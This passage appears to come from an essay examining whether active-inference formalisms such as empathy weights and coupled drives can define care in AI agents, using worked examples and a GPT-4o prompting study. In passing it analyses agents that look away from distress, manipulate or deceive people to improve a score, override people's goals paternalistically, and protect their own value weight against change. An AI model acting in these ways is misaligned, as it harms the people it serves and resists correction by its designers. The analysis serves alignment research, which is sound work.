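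This worry is more than theoretical because they also propose, as a principle, weakening an AI system's priors to prevent it from fixating on one goal. They would raise the priors, including those that represent its goals, to a power α below 1. If the agent prefers others to be well rather than unwell by 0.95 to 0.05, an α of 0.5 reduces this to about 0.81 to 0.19, and an α of 0 removes the preference. To preserve care, a designer would have to exempt it from this weakening or find a reason why an open-minded agent would keep it.

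Laukkonen and colleagues' pilot experiment used prompts rather than either formula. They gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI language model, 100 harmful requests from the AILuminate safety benchmark. They compared unmodified requests with six ways of prompting the model to reflect on contemplative principles, including one that combined the principles. Another language model scored the answers on seven criteria. Most of the contemplative prompts produced significantly safer answers, and the combined prompt did especially well in categories such as self-harm and hate speech.

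The result suggests that these prompts can improve a language model's answers. The model had no variable for a self-boundary and no adjustable precision for distress, so the experiment doesn't test whether changing either would make an agent caring. The experiment compared the prompts with unmodified requests, so it also can't separate the effect of Buddhist ideas from that of any reminder to think carefully about harm.

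### Looking away

An agent that helps in order to relieve its own distress might find an easier way to relieve it. Someone upset by a beggar can give money or cross the street. Yoshida and Man's agents never faced this choice, because the simulation always showed them either the Partner's true energy or the Partner's expression.

In the simplest world, a hungry Partner adds 1.50 to the Possessor's drive. Feeding the Partner removes nearly all of that but puts the Possessor at risk of hunger. If the Possessor could turn its back without penalty, and its estimate of the Partner's drive then fell to zero, turning away would remove all of the added drive and let the Possessor eat in the meantime. The coupled agent would therefore turn away and let the Partner starve.

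Active inference has the same problem if the agent's preferences are about what it observes. Suppose it prefers a contented face to a distressed one by 0.95 to 0.05, and a blank wall counts as no distress. If it knows that the other person is suffering, watching without helping has an expected free energy of 3.00, and looking at the wall has 0.05. Curiosity isn't enough to change this. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that the person is suffering, the information it would gain lowers the expected free energy of looking at them from 1.52 to 0.83, which is still far worse than the wall. The ambiguity term doesn't help either, because it penalizes a noisy view of a face but not a wall that looks the same however the person is doing.

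Making the agent more sensitive to distress gives it a stronger incentive to look away. If the agent knows that the person is suffering but the face shows it only 80% of the time, looking scores 2.41. Doubling the precision, as in the crying example, makes the face show suffering more reliably and raises the score to 2.82, so the agent gains more by looking away.

The remedy is to put the preference on the other person's state instead of on the agent's view of it. An agent that believes its neighbour is hungry, and knows that hunger lasts until someone brings food, will still predict a hungry neighbour after turning away. Looking at the wall then scores 3.00, and feeding the neighbour scores 0.05 plus any penalty for providing the food. This requires a model in which other people continue to exist while the agent isn't watching, which simple coupling lacks.

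Even then, the agent has a reason to deal only with the suffering it knows about. It will look for people in trouble only if it plans far enough ahead to see that finding them would let it help. Cells joined by open gap junctions seem unable to ignore a neighbour's signal, because the signal is already inside them, but these channels can close. Doctor and colleagues report that when tissue loses these connections inappropriately, cells go back to multiplying for themselves and treat the rest of the body as an external environment, which appears as cancer.

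### Needs unlike one's own

Yoshida and Man's agents have the same face, food and ideal energy level. The Possessor learns from itself what hunger looks like, and it judges the Partner's health by its own ideal. If the Partner's ideal energy were 0.5 instead of 0, the Possessor would register a deviation when the Partner was in perfect health and withhold food. Once the Partner's energy fell to 0, the Possessor would register no deviation, and the Partner would be left permanently short of what it needed.

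Some misreadings do little damage. Coupled agents with untrained decoders often still fed their partners, which helped because both agents needed food. The compassionate robot in Okada and Yanagisawa's corridor could also be wrong about the person's preference and still be considerate. When needs differ more, an agent that misreads them can't count on helping by luck. A robot with a battery could learn from its own case what low charge looks like in another robot, but it has no state from which to learn what grief looks like in a person.

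High precision can also mislead an agent, because one that relied heavily on crying would be almost sure that a person who suffers quietly is fine. If the person in the crying example stays silent, the probability the agent assigns to distress falls from 0.2 to 0.06 with normal precision and to 0.015 with double the precision.

Sullberg lists recognition among the requirements for compassion, meaning that a system can recognise stress in forms unlike its own and find out what others need. One way to find out would be to infer another agent's ideal state from what that agent works to restore, as a gardener does when a plant turns towards the window. But this inference requires behaviour, and the Partner in Yoshida and Man's simplest world can't act. Patients in a coma, newborn babies and many animals in distress offer a carer similarly little evidence.

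### Taking over someone else's goals

Whether a larger self makes an agent kinder depends on how the agent combines everyone's needs. In Yoshida and Man's five-position world, the ideal energy level is 0, an agent's drive is the square of its energy, and the Possessor adds half the Partner's drive to its own. If the Possessor has an energy of 0.5 and the Partner −0.5, the combined drive is 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so the Possessor has a reason to share. If the two instead merged into a single self with a single energy store, their total would be 0, and the merged agent would detect no problem even with one body overfed and the other starving.

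Tissues work somewhat like this. An organism can sacrifice cells for the sake of an organ, and a cell that goes back to its own goals counts as diseased. An agent that regarded a person as part of itself might likewise treat their wish to leave a marriage or a religious community as a malfunction. It might also manage their diet without asking, as it manages its own temperature. Doctor and colleagues ask what merging with other selves would mean and whether we want it, but they don't answer.

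Adopting another's goals can also go wrong when those goals are bad. If stress is any gap between someone's goals and their situation, a frustrated tyrant has a lot of stress, and conquest would relieve it. A bodhisattva would have to weigh this against the stress of the people the tyrant wants to conquer. Neither Doctor and colleagues nor Laukkonen and colleagues gives a rule for this. Coupling to hunger avoids the problem, because a tyrant's need for food threatens nobody. But an agent that responded only to bodily needs would not help someone who was well fed but lonely.

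## Whether the formalisms define care or only redescribe it

Each of these accounts attaches a word such as care, empathy or wellbeing to a quantity: a weight on someone else's score, a shared drive, or the evidence for a person's model of the world. The formula helps to explain care only if some observation could count against it. The old claim that people always do what they most want fails this test. If a neighbour gives money to a beggar, the neighbour wanted to give, and if the neighbour walks past, the neighbour wanted to keep the money. Because the claim fits either outcome, it can't help anyone predict what the neighbour will do next.

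### What an operational definition needs

An operational definition of care would need a quantity that researchers specify in advance, a way to measure it, and some behaviour that would count as evidence against care. Doctors often define fever this way, as a body temperature above 38°C. They set the threshold in advance, measure temperature with a thermometer, and conclude that a patient at 37°C has no fever, even if the patient looks flushed.

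The empathy weight, λ, can meet this standard. Suppose an experimenter lets an agent give up points so that someone else gains, and a point is worth the same to both. If the agent is indifferent between keeping 1 point and letting the other have 4, then 4λ = 1 − λ, so λ is 0.2. The weighted rule predicts the agent will refuse to give up 3 points so that the other gains 10, because 0.2 × 10 is less than 0.8 × 3. If the agent keeps accepting that offer, the rule is wrong or the agent's weight isn't constant.

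Someone could still defend the rule by deciding afterwards that the other agent must have valued those 10 points at more than 12. The test therefore works only if researchers establish beforehand what the outcomes are worth to both parties. They can read this from a simulated agent's program, but for people they have to estimate it from other choices, which may already reflect concern for someone else. For example, a guest who always orders the cheapest meal may like it or may want to save the host money.

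### The argument for mere redescription

A sceptic can argue that active inference adds only vocabulary, because almost any behaviour minimizes free energy given suitable preferences. Suppose a nurse comforts distressed patients 70% of the time and ignores them 30% of the time. A modeller can give the nurse preferred probabilities of 0.7 for "comforted" and 0.3 for "ignored", and assume that each action reliably produces its outcome. The expected free energy of each action is then the negative logarithm of its preferred probability, and at a precision of 1 the softmax returns exactly 0.7 and 0.3. The same procedure fits a bully who torments classmates 70% of the time, and it would fit any other frequencies equally well.

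The complete class theorem, a more general result, supports this premise. Andrews (2021) explains in *The math is not the territory* that the theorem implies that any decision procedure that minimizes some loss is, under certain assumptions, the best Bayesian procedure for some set of prior beliefs. Proponents accept much of this. Da Costa and colleagues call it a tautology that a system's most likely behaviour maximizes the evidence for a model of its world. An online essay, *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, criticizes the principle as a tautology and notes that Friston agrees that it is one. It adds that every proven theorem is a tautology in this sense, so a tautology can still be useful.

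The sceptic next argues that the content must lie in the preferences, because if the nurse and the bully both minimize free energy, only their preferences distinguish them. Da Costa and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that behaviour in active inference depends only on the generative model. Designing an aligned agent therefore means choosing the right model, which they call an open problem. Torresan and colleagues add that researchers have hardly studied how to specify preferences. They also describe an easy way to convert a reinforcement learning problem into an active inference one, by treating the reward as an observation that the agent prefers. Someone could convert a caring reinforcement learner into a caring active inference agent this way without learning anything new about care.

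The last premise concerns the empathy weight, the one worked-out rule for counting another agent's score. Since the program computes expected free energy as expected payoff with the sign reversed, an agent that looks one round ahead and isn't learning about its partner maximizes

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × other's payoff

Dividing by 1 − λ gives the form that economists have long used for altruism:

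own payoff + α × other's payoff, where α = λ / (1 − λ)

A λ of 0.2 corresponds to an altruism coefficient of 0.25, and a λ of 0.5 to a coefficient of 1. As with two separate weights, the rescaling affects only the precision. An economist's agent with a coefficient of 1 and a precision of 2 therefore makes the same choices as an empathic agent with λ = 0.5 and a precision of 4, so no experiment on their choices could distinguish them.

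Albarracin and colleagues describe λ as similar to some approaches in game theory, citing 1993 papers by Matthew Rabin and by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes. In Rabin's model, how much a person values another's payoff depends on how kind they believe the other is being, whereas a fixed λ does not change with such beliefs.

If all three premises hold, "empathy" in these models is a new name for the existing altruism coefficient. The premises do seem to hold for the agents that researchers have built so far. But they don't show that the coefficient is meaningless, because it can be used to make predictions, as with the offer of 10 points, whatever researchers call it.

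### What an empty formalism can still do

Andrews agrees that the free energy principle is empty but doesn't count this against it. Andrews distinguishes a model's mathematical structure from its construal, which is what a scientist takes the mathematics to be about. For example, Alfred Lotka proposed equations for chemical reactions in 1910, and Vito Volterra later used equations of the same form to explain why predatory fish flourished in the Adriatic when the First World War stopped most fishing. Biologists can test the claim that the equations describe fish, but not the equations alone. Andrews therefore thinks that critics who demand falsifiable predictions from the principle itself are making a category mistake, and that researchers have to judge each model built on it separately.

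In physics, "free energy" referred to a measurable property of matter. Hinton and others borrowed the mathematics for machine learning, where the quantity became purely statistical, and Friston took it from there. Andrews warns that a term's meaning in one field tends to carry over into the next. The risk of being misled is greater when researchers label parts of a formula "wellbeing" or "care", because those words have far more meaning than "free energy" does.

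Andrews's defence suits the empathy weight better than it suits Da Costa and colleagues' measure of wellbeing. A model with a fixed λ and fixed payoffs gives definite predictions about what an agent will do. The measure of wellbeing is harder to defend this way. Andrews criticizes two philosophers, Colombo and Wright, for considering the idea that the principle is only a modeller's tool and then assuming that its probabilities are more than that, but a measure of wellbeing needs the same assumption. If a generative model is only a convenient description of Ruth, two scientists could describe her behaviour equally well with different models and assign her different levels of wellbeing, even though how well she is doing can't depend on which model they choose.

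In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) respond to the charge that proponents of the free energy principle mistake their map for the territory. They argue that the principle is a scientist's model of things that themselves behave as if they modelled their surroundings, so we can talk about a creature's model without confusing the two. On this view, we can also say that a helper models the person it helps. But the same behaviour can fit several different models, so Ruth's score remains uncertain. Modelling a person also doesn't amount to caring about them, since the bully models the victim too, and probably does it well.

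*Response to Karl Friston*, a post on a philosophy blog, offers a more modest defence. It compares the principle with Galileo's law that a ball rolling down one slope will climb to the same height on another. The law is true in an idealized model, which is not a flaw. The idealization is useful because people know how to approach it. They can make the slope smoother, and the ball will come closer to its original height. A theorist who wanted to defend the weighted rule as an idealization would need a similar way to approach it. One candidate is to increase the helper's knowledge of what the other person wants. If the rule captures care, the helper's choices should come closer to its predictions as that knowledge grows.

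### Desires as predictions

Critics have also objected to the way active inference represents desires as predictions. Andrews reports that the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that the free energy principle either faces the dark room problem or is something like an idealized model from which scientists can start to develop explanations. The dark room problem is that a creature that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that people expect food, light and company, not a life in a dark room. This solves the problem by giving people the right preferences. Similarly, a designer can keep a caring agent from spending its time looking at a blank wall by making it prefer that others are well, but then the preference, rather than the avoidance of surprise, explains the care.

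Andrews sides with the modest half of the dilemma and agrees with Klein that the approach's success depends on the detailed models it produces. This leaves open whether one probability can serve as both a belief and a desire. A hospice nurse may believe that a patient has a 1% chance of recovering and still want the patient to recover. Kiefer mentions a version of the theory in which the agent's preferences are its ordinary predictive model with its actions averaged out. An average can't exceed the highest number in it, so if nothing the nurse can do gives the patient more than a 1% chance, the averaged model gives recovery a probability of at most 1%.

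Kiefer could reply that the average should cover how things generally go, not only this patient. That would give the nurse the right preference on an ordinary ward, where most patients recover, but in a hospice, where hardly anyone does, the model would still assign the nurse a preference for death over recovery. Modellers can avoid this result by specifying the preferences separately, as many do. The preferences are then ordinary desires written in the notation of probability, which is harmless but no longer shows that desires are predictions.

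### The common-currency defence

Albarracin and colleagues don't claim that the separation of prediction from valuation is unique to active inference, and they point to related results in other frameworks. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a robot tries to learn a human's reward function, which the designer has defined as the robot's own. In work on empowerment, an agent helps someone else because it values the range of options open to them.

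They claim that active inference provides "a common currency". An agent's own preferences, its partner's welfare and the value of learning about the partner all count as expected free energy, so the agent can trade them off directly. They say that a sophisticated Bayesian reinforcement learner could make the same trade-offs, but its designer would have to add an exploration bonus and a term for other agents separately, whereas active inference derives both from one objective.

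They are right about the exploration bonus, at least for the standard score. Kiefer notes that expected free energy without any preferences reduces to information gain, so the formula already includes curiosity. It also gives one nat of information the same weight as one nat of preference, and the designer can't adjust one without the other. But they are wrong about the term for other agents. The expected free energy of a single agent contains no λ, and its derivation doesn't set a value for one. A designer has to add the other agent and choose its weight, as in reinforcement learning.

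In their program, the payoffs and the learning bonus also no longer share a unit. The payoffs are in game points and the bonus is in nats, so scaling up the payoffs makes the bonus count for relatively less. A defender could say that the points are log preferences, so a gap of 5 points means the agent considers one outcome about 148 times as probable as another. That would fix the conversion rate between points and nats, but only by adding an assumption about how much the agent cares about points.

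### What would show that the currency matters

A designer could give an agent one objective, with no special instruction to ask questions, and check whether it asks about another's needs. Suppose a helper is making a drink for a friend and thinks the friend is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The friend gives the favourite drink a preferred probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Guessing gives the friend an average log preference of −1.20, and asking first raises it to −0.11. With λ = 0.5, an ordinary altruist who treats log preferences as payoffs would ask as long as asking reduced the helper's own payoff by less than about 1.1 nats.

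So an unprompted question is not enough, because an altruist without any curiosity would ask it too. An agent with the learning bonus would also value the answer itself at 0.69 nats and would sacrifice up to about 2.5 nats to get it. If there is only tea in the house, the altruist has no use for the answer and would sacrifice nothing for it, while the curious agent would still sacrifice up to 1.4 nats. Researchers could measure an agent's preferences in one set of choices and check whether they predict how much it will sacrifice for such answers in another.

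This test would support active inference, but it wouldn't necessarily be evidence of care. People do ask how a friend is when they can't help, and the friend may be glad of it, but they also ask out of nosiness. A helper could correctly minimize expected free energy and still behave badly, for example by continuing to question a grieving person because each answer was informative.

Researchers can't yet run this test on Albarracin and colleagues' agents. The agents' learning bonus rewards learning about the partner's λ, not its needs, which the agent already knows from the payoff table. Albarracin and colleagues also say that measuring the bonus's effect on behaviour will require a dedicated ablation, in which researchers remove one component and rerun the simulation, as Maisto and colleagues did with their maze agents.

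A rule that used the whole of the other agent's expected free energy would also differ from a weighted sum of payoffs because it would count what the other agent learns. Suppose a patient thinks there is an even chance of having a certain harmless gene, and nobody can do anything with the result. Telling the patient would improve their expected free energy by 0.69 nats, though it wouldn't lead to any better outcome. This might capture something that a sum of payoffs leaves out, since many people want to know the truth about themselves. But counting information this way also makes a helper rate showing a friend the result of a coin toss as highly as securing what the friend wants. At present, theorists have to choose between this distinctive rule, which sometimes leads to foolish help, and a rule that leads to sensible help but is already familiar to economists.

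### Three tests for care

The vocabulary matters less if researchers can agree on what a caring agent would do. Three questions separate care from things that resemble it:

1. Does the help continue when it brings the helper nothing?
2. Does it follow the other's good when the other's needs change?
3. Does the helper decline to improve its score by altering the other?

An agent that fails the first test is helping in exchange for something, one that fails the second is following a routine, and one that fails the third is only optimizing a number. The table applies these tests to the main formalisms.

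| Formalism | Help without benefit | Changed needs | Altering the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the other | No | Only for the agent's own plans | Nothing prevents deception |
| Sharing a goal | No; the maze leader needs the follower | No | Nothing prevents manipulation |
| First Law, by Da Costa and colleagues | Yes, on paper | Only as the person's model changes | Fails; lower expectations count as less harm |
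| Empathy weight, by Albarracin and colleagues | Yes, in simulation | Not tested; the payoffs never change | Not tested; the rule would reward it |
| Coupled hunger, by Yoshida and Man | Yes, in simulation | Yes for more or less hunger, no for a different ideal | Not tested; a faked expression would count |

The first test needs a measure of the helper's benefit that excludes the other agent. Every active inference agent acts to lower its score, so if a lower score counted as a benefit, no agent could pass. With the empathy weight, researchers can use the agent's own payoff. The agent that kept cooperating with a constant defector earned 0.00 per round, so it passes easily. With coupled hunger, they can use the Possessor's own energy, which falls when it gives food away. But Laukkonen and colleagues want an agent that doesn't treat the line between self and others as fundamental. If such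 an agent really had no separate interests, the test couldn't be applied, because there would be no way to identify what the agent gave up by helping.

For the second test, suppose the partner's needs reverse halfway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so that it now gets from the agent's defection what it used to get from the agent's cooperation, and vice versa. If the partner always defects, an agent with λ = 0.6 that still relied on the old payoffs would keep cooperating. It would earn 0 and its partner 1, whereas defecting would earn it 1 and its partner 5.

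The agent couldn't discover the mistake by watching its partner. A self-interested partner earns more by defecting under both the old and new payoffs, whatever the agent does, so its behavior wouldn't change. The agent would have to ask, so a drive to learn about another's needs would matter most in this case. Testing it would be a better experiment than running another round of the standard game.

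The third test is the hardest to pass together with the second. A helper that follows someone's current preferences can gain by changing them, as Ruth's helper could by persuading her to expect less food. Fixing the helper's standard in advance removes that incentive, but the helper then misses changes in what the person needs.

To pass both tests, a helper has to distinguish changes it caused from changes that would have happened anyway. It could score outcomes by the preferences the person would have had if the helper had done nothing. Da Costa and colleagues mention research that uses causal models to identify what an agent has an incentive to influence, and suggest that agents able to learn the structure of their world might build such models themselves and measure how much deception is occurring. This looks like the most promising approach, though it needs an exception for changes people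 ask for. Someone who wants help to stop smoking is asking to have a desire removed, and a helper that refused to change that desire would not be respecting them.

None of the formalisms passes all three tests, but some are specific enough about care that they can fail them. In simulation, the empathy weight and the coupled drive already define one part of care, the willingness to accept a loss for someone else's benefit.

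### Whose care is it?

When a designer sets λ to 0.6, the caring seems to be the designer's rather than the agent's. Albarracin and colleagues call λ "a structural placeholder" for motivation and acknowledge that their model can show what valuing others does but not where it comes from.

An outside origin doesn't by itself show that the care belongs to someone else, though. Evolution and upbringing gave parents their capacity to love their children, and we still consider the love theirs. Albarracin and colleagues suggest similar origins for λ. An agent could adjust it during an interaction, learn it over a lifetime of interactions, or inherit it from ancestors that did well.

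These origins might not produce much care. Suppose a fraction x of a population has λ = 0.6, the rest have λ = 0, and they meet at random to play the standard game. The caring agents earn about 3x per round, because only other caring agents cooperate with them. The selfish ones earn about 5x + (1 − x), which is more at every value of x. If earnings determined how many offspring each agent had, the caring agents would disappear. They would survive if they could find each other, since two caring agents earn 3 each and two selfish ones earn 1 each. An evolved λ would therefore depend on the society it evolved in, and it isn't obvious that this makes it more the agent's own than a value set by a designer.

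It seems more useful to ask what an agent would do if it could change λ, the weight it gives to its partner's payoff. Suppose an agent playing against a constant defector could set λ to 0 for all future rounds. If it keeps its present λ and cooperates, it earns 0 and its partner earns 5, which the agent values at 5λ. If it sets λ to 0, it will defect and both will earn 1, which it now values at 1. An agent that could foresee this would keep any λ above 0.2, even though its partner was exploiting it. The concern is the agent's own in the sense that the agent would protect it. But a spiteful agent could protect its spite by the same reasoning, so this doesn't show whether the motive is good.

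Albarracin and colleagues would prefer to replace λ with something like a social need. They suggest giving agents a demand for affiliation that only their partners' welfare could satisfy. This would connect care to the agent's other motives, so it might grow when the agent was lonely and compete with hunger or fatigue. The designer would still have to write the rule linking the need to the partner's welfare. If the rule linked the need to the partner's company instead, the agent might do whatever kept the partner from leaving.

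### Care without feeling

Albarracin and colleagues say that their model captures the motive to help without emotional contagion or shared feeling. Some people will object that this leaves out the most important part of care. The embodiment-based accounts that Albarracin and colleagues cite partly support this objection, since they argue that stable care requires an agent to have needs of its own. But an agent may have needs without feelings. For example, the Possessor in Yoshida and Man's simulation has an energy level that can fall too low, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it feels hungry.

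Care probably doesn't require feeling at every moment. A sleeping parent still cares about their child, and a surgeon may help a patient more by feeling very little during the operation. But both can feel concern at other times. Examples of people can't show whether something that never feels anything can care, because people who care also have feelings.

Some people with psychopathic traits understand others well but show little concern for them. This doesn't establish that they lack a feeling, because a low weight on other people's outcomes would produce the same behaviour. Albarracin and colleagues compare psychopathy to an agent that predicts its partner but has a low λ, though they call the analogy coarse.

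If feelings affect how people help, researchers can look for the effect. Distress might, for example, draw a helper's attention to needs that no model had anticipated and that an agent without distress might miss. Researchers could then add a quantity with the same effect to a formalism and test agents with and without it. If a feeling made no difference to behaviour, no operational definition based on behaviour could include it. Someone who thinks care is essentially a feeling could then accept every result about λ or coupled drives and still deny that any of these agents cares.
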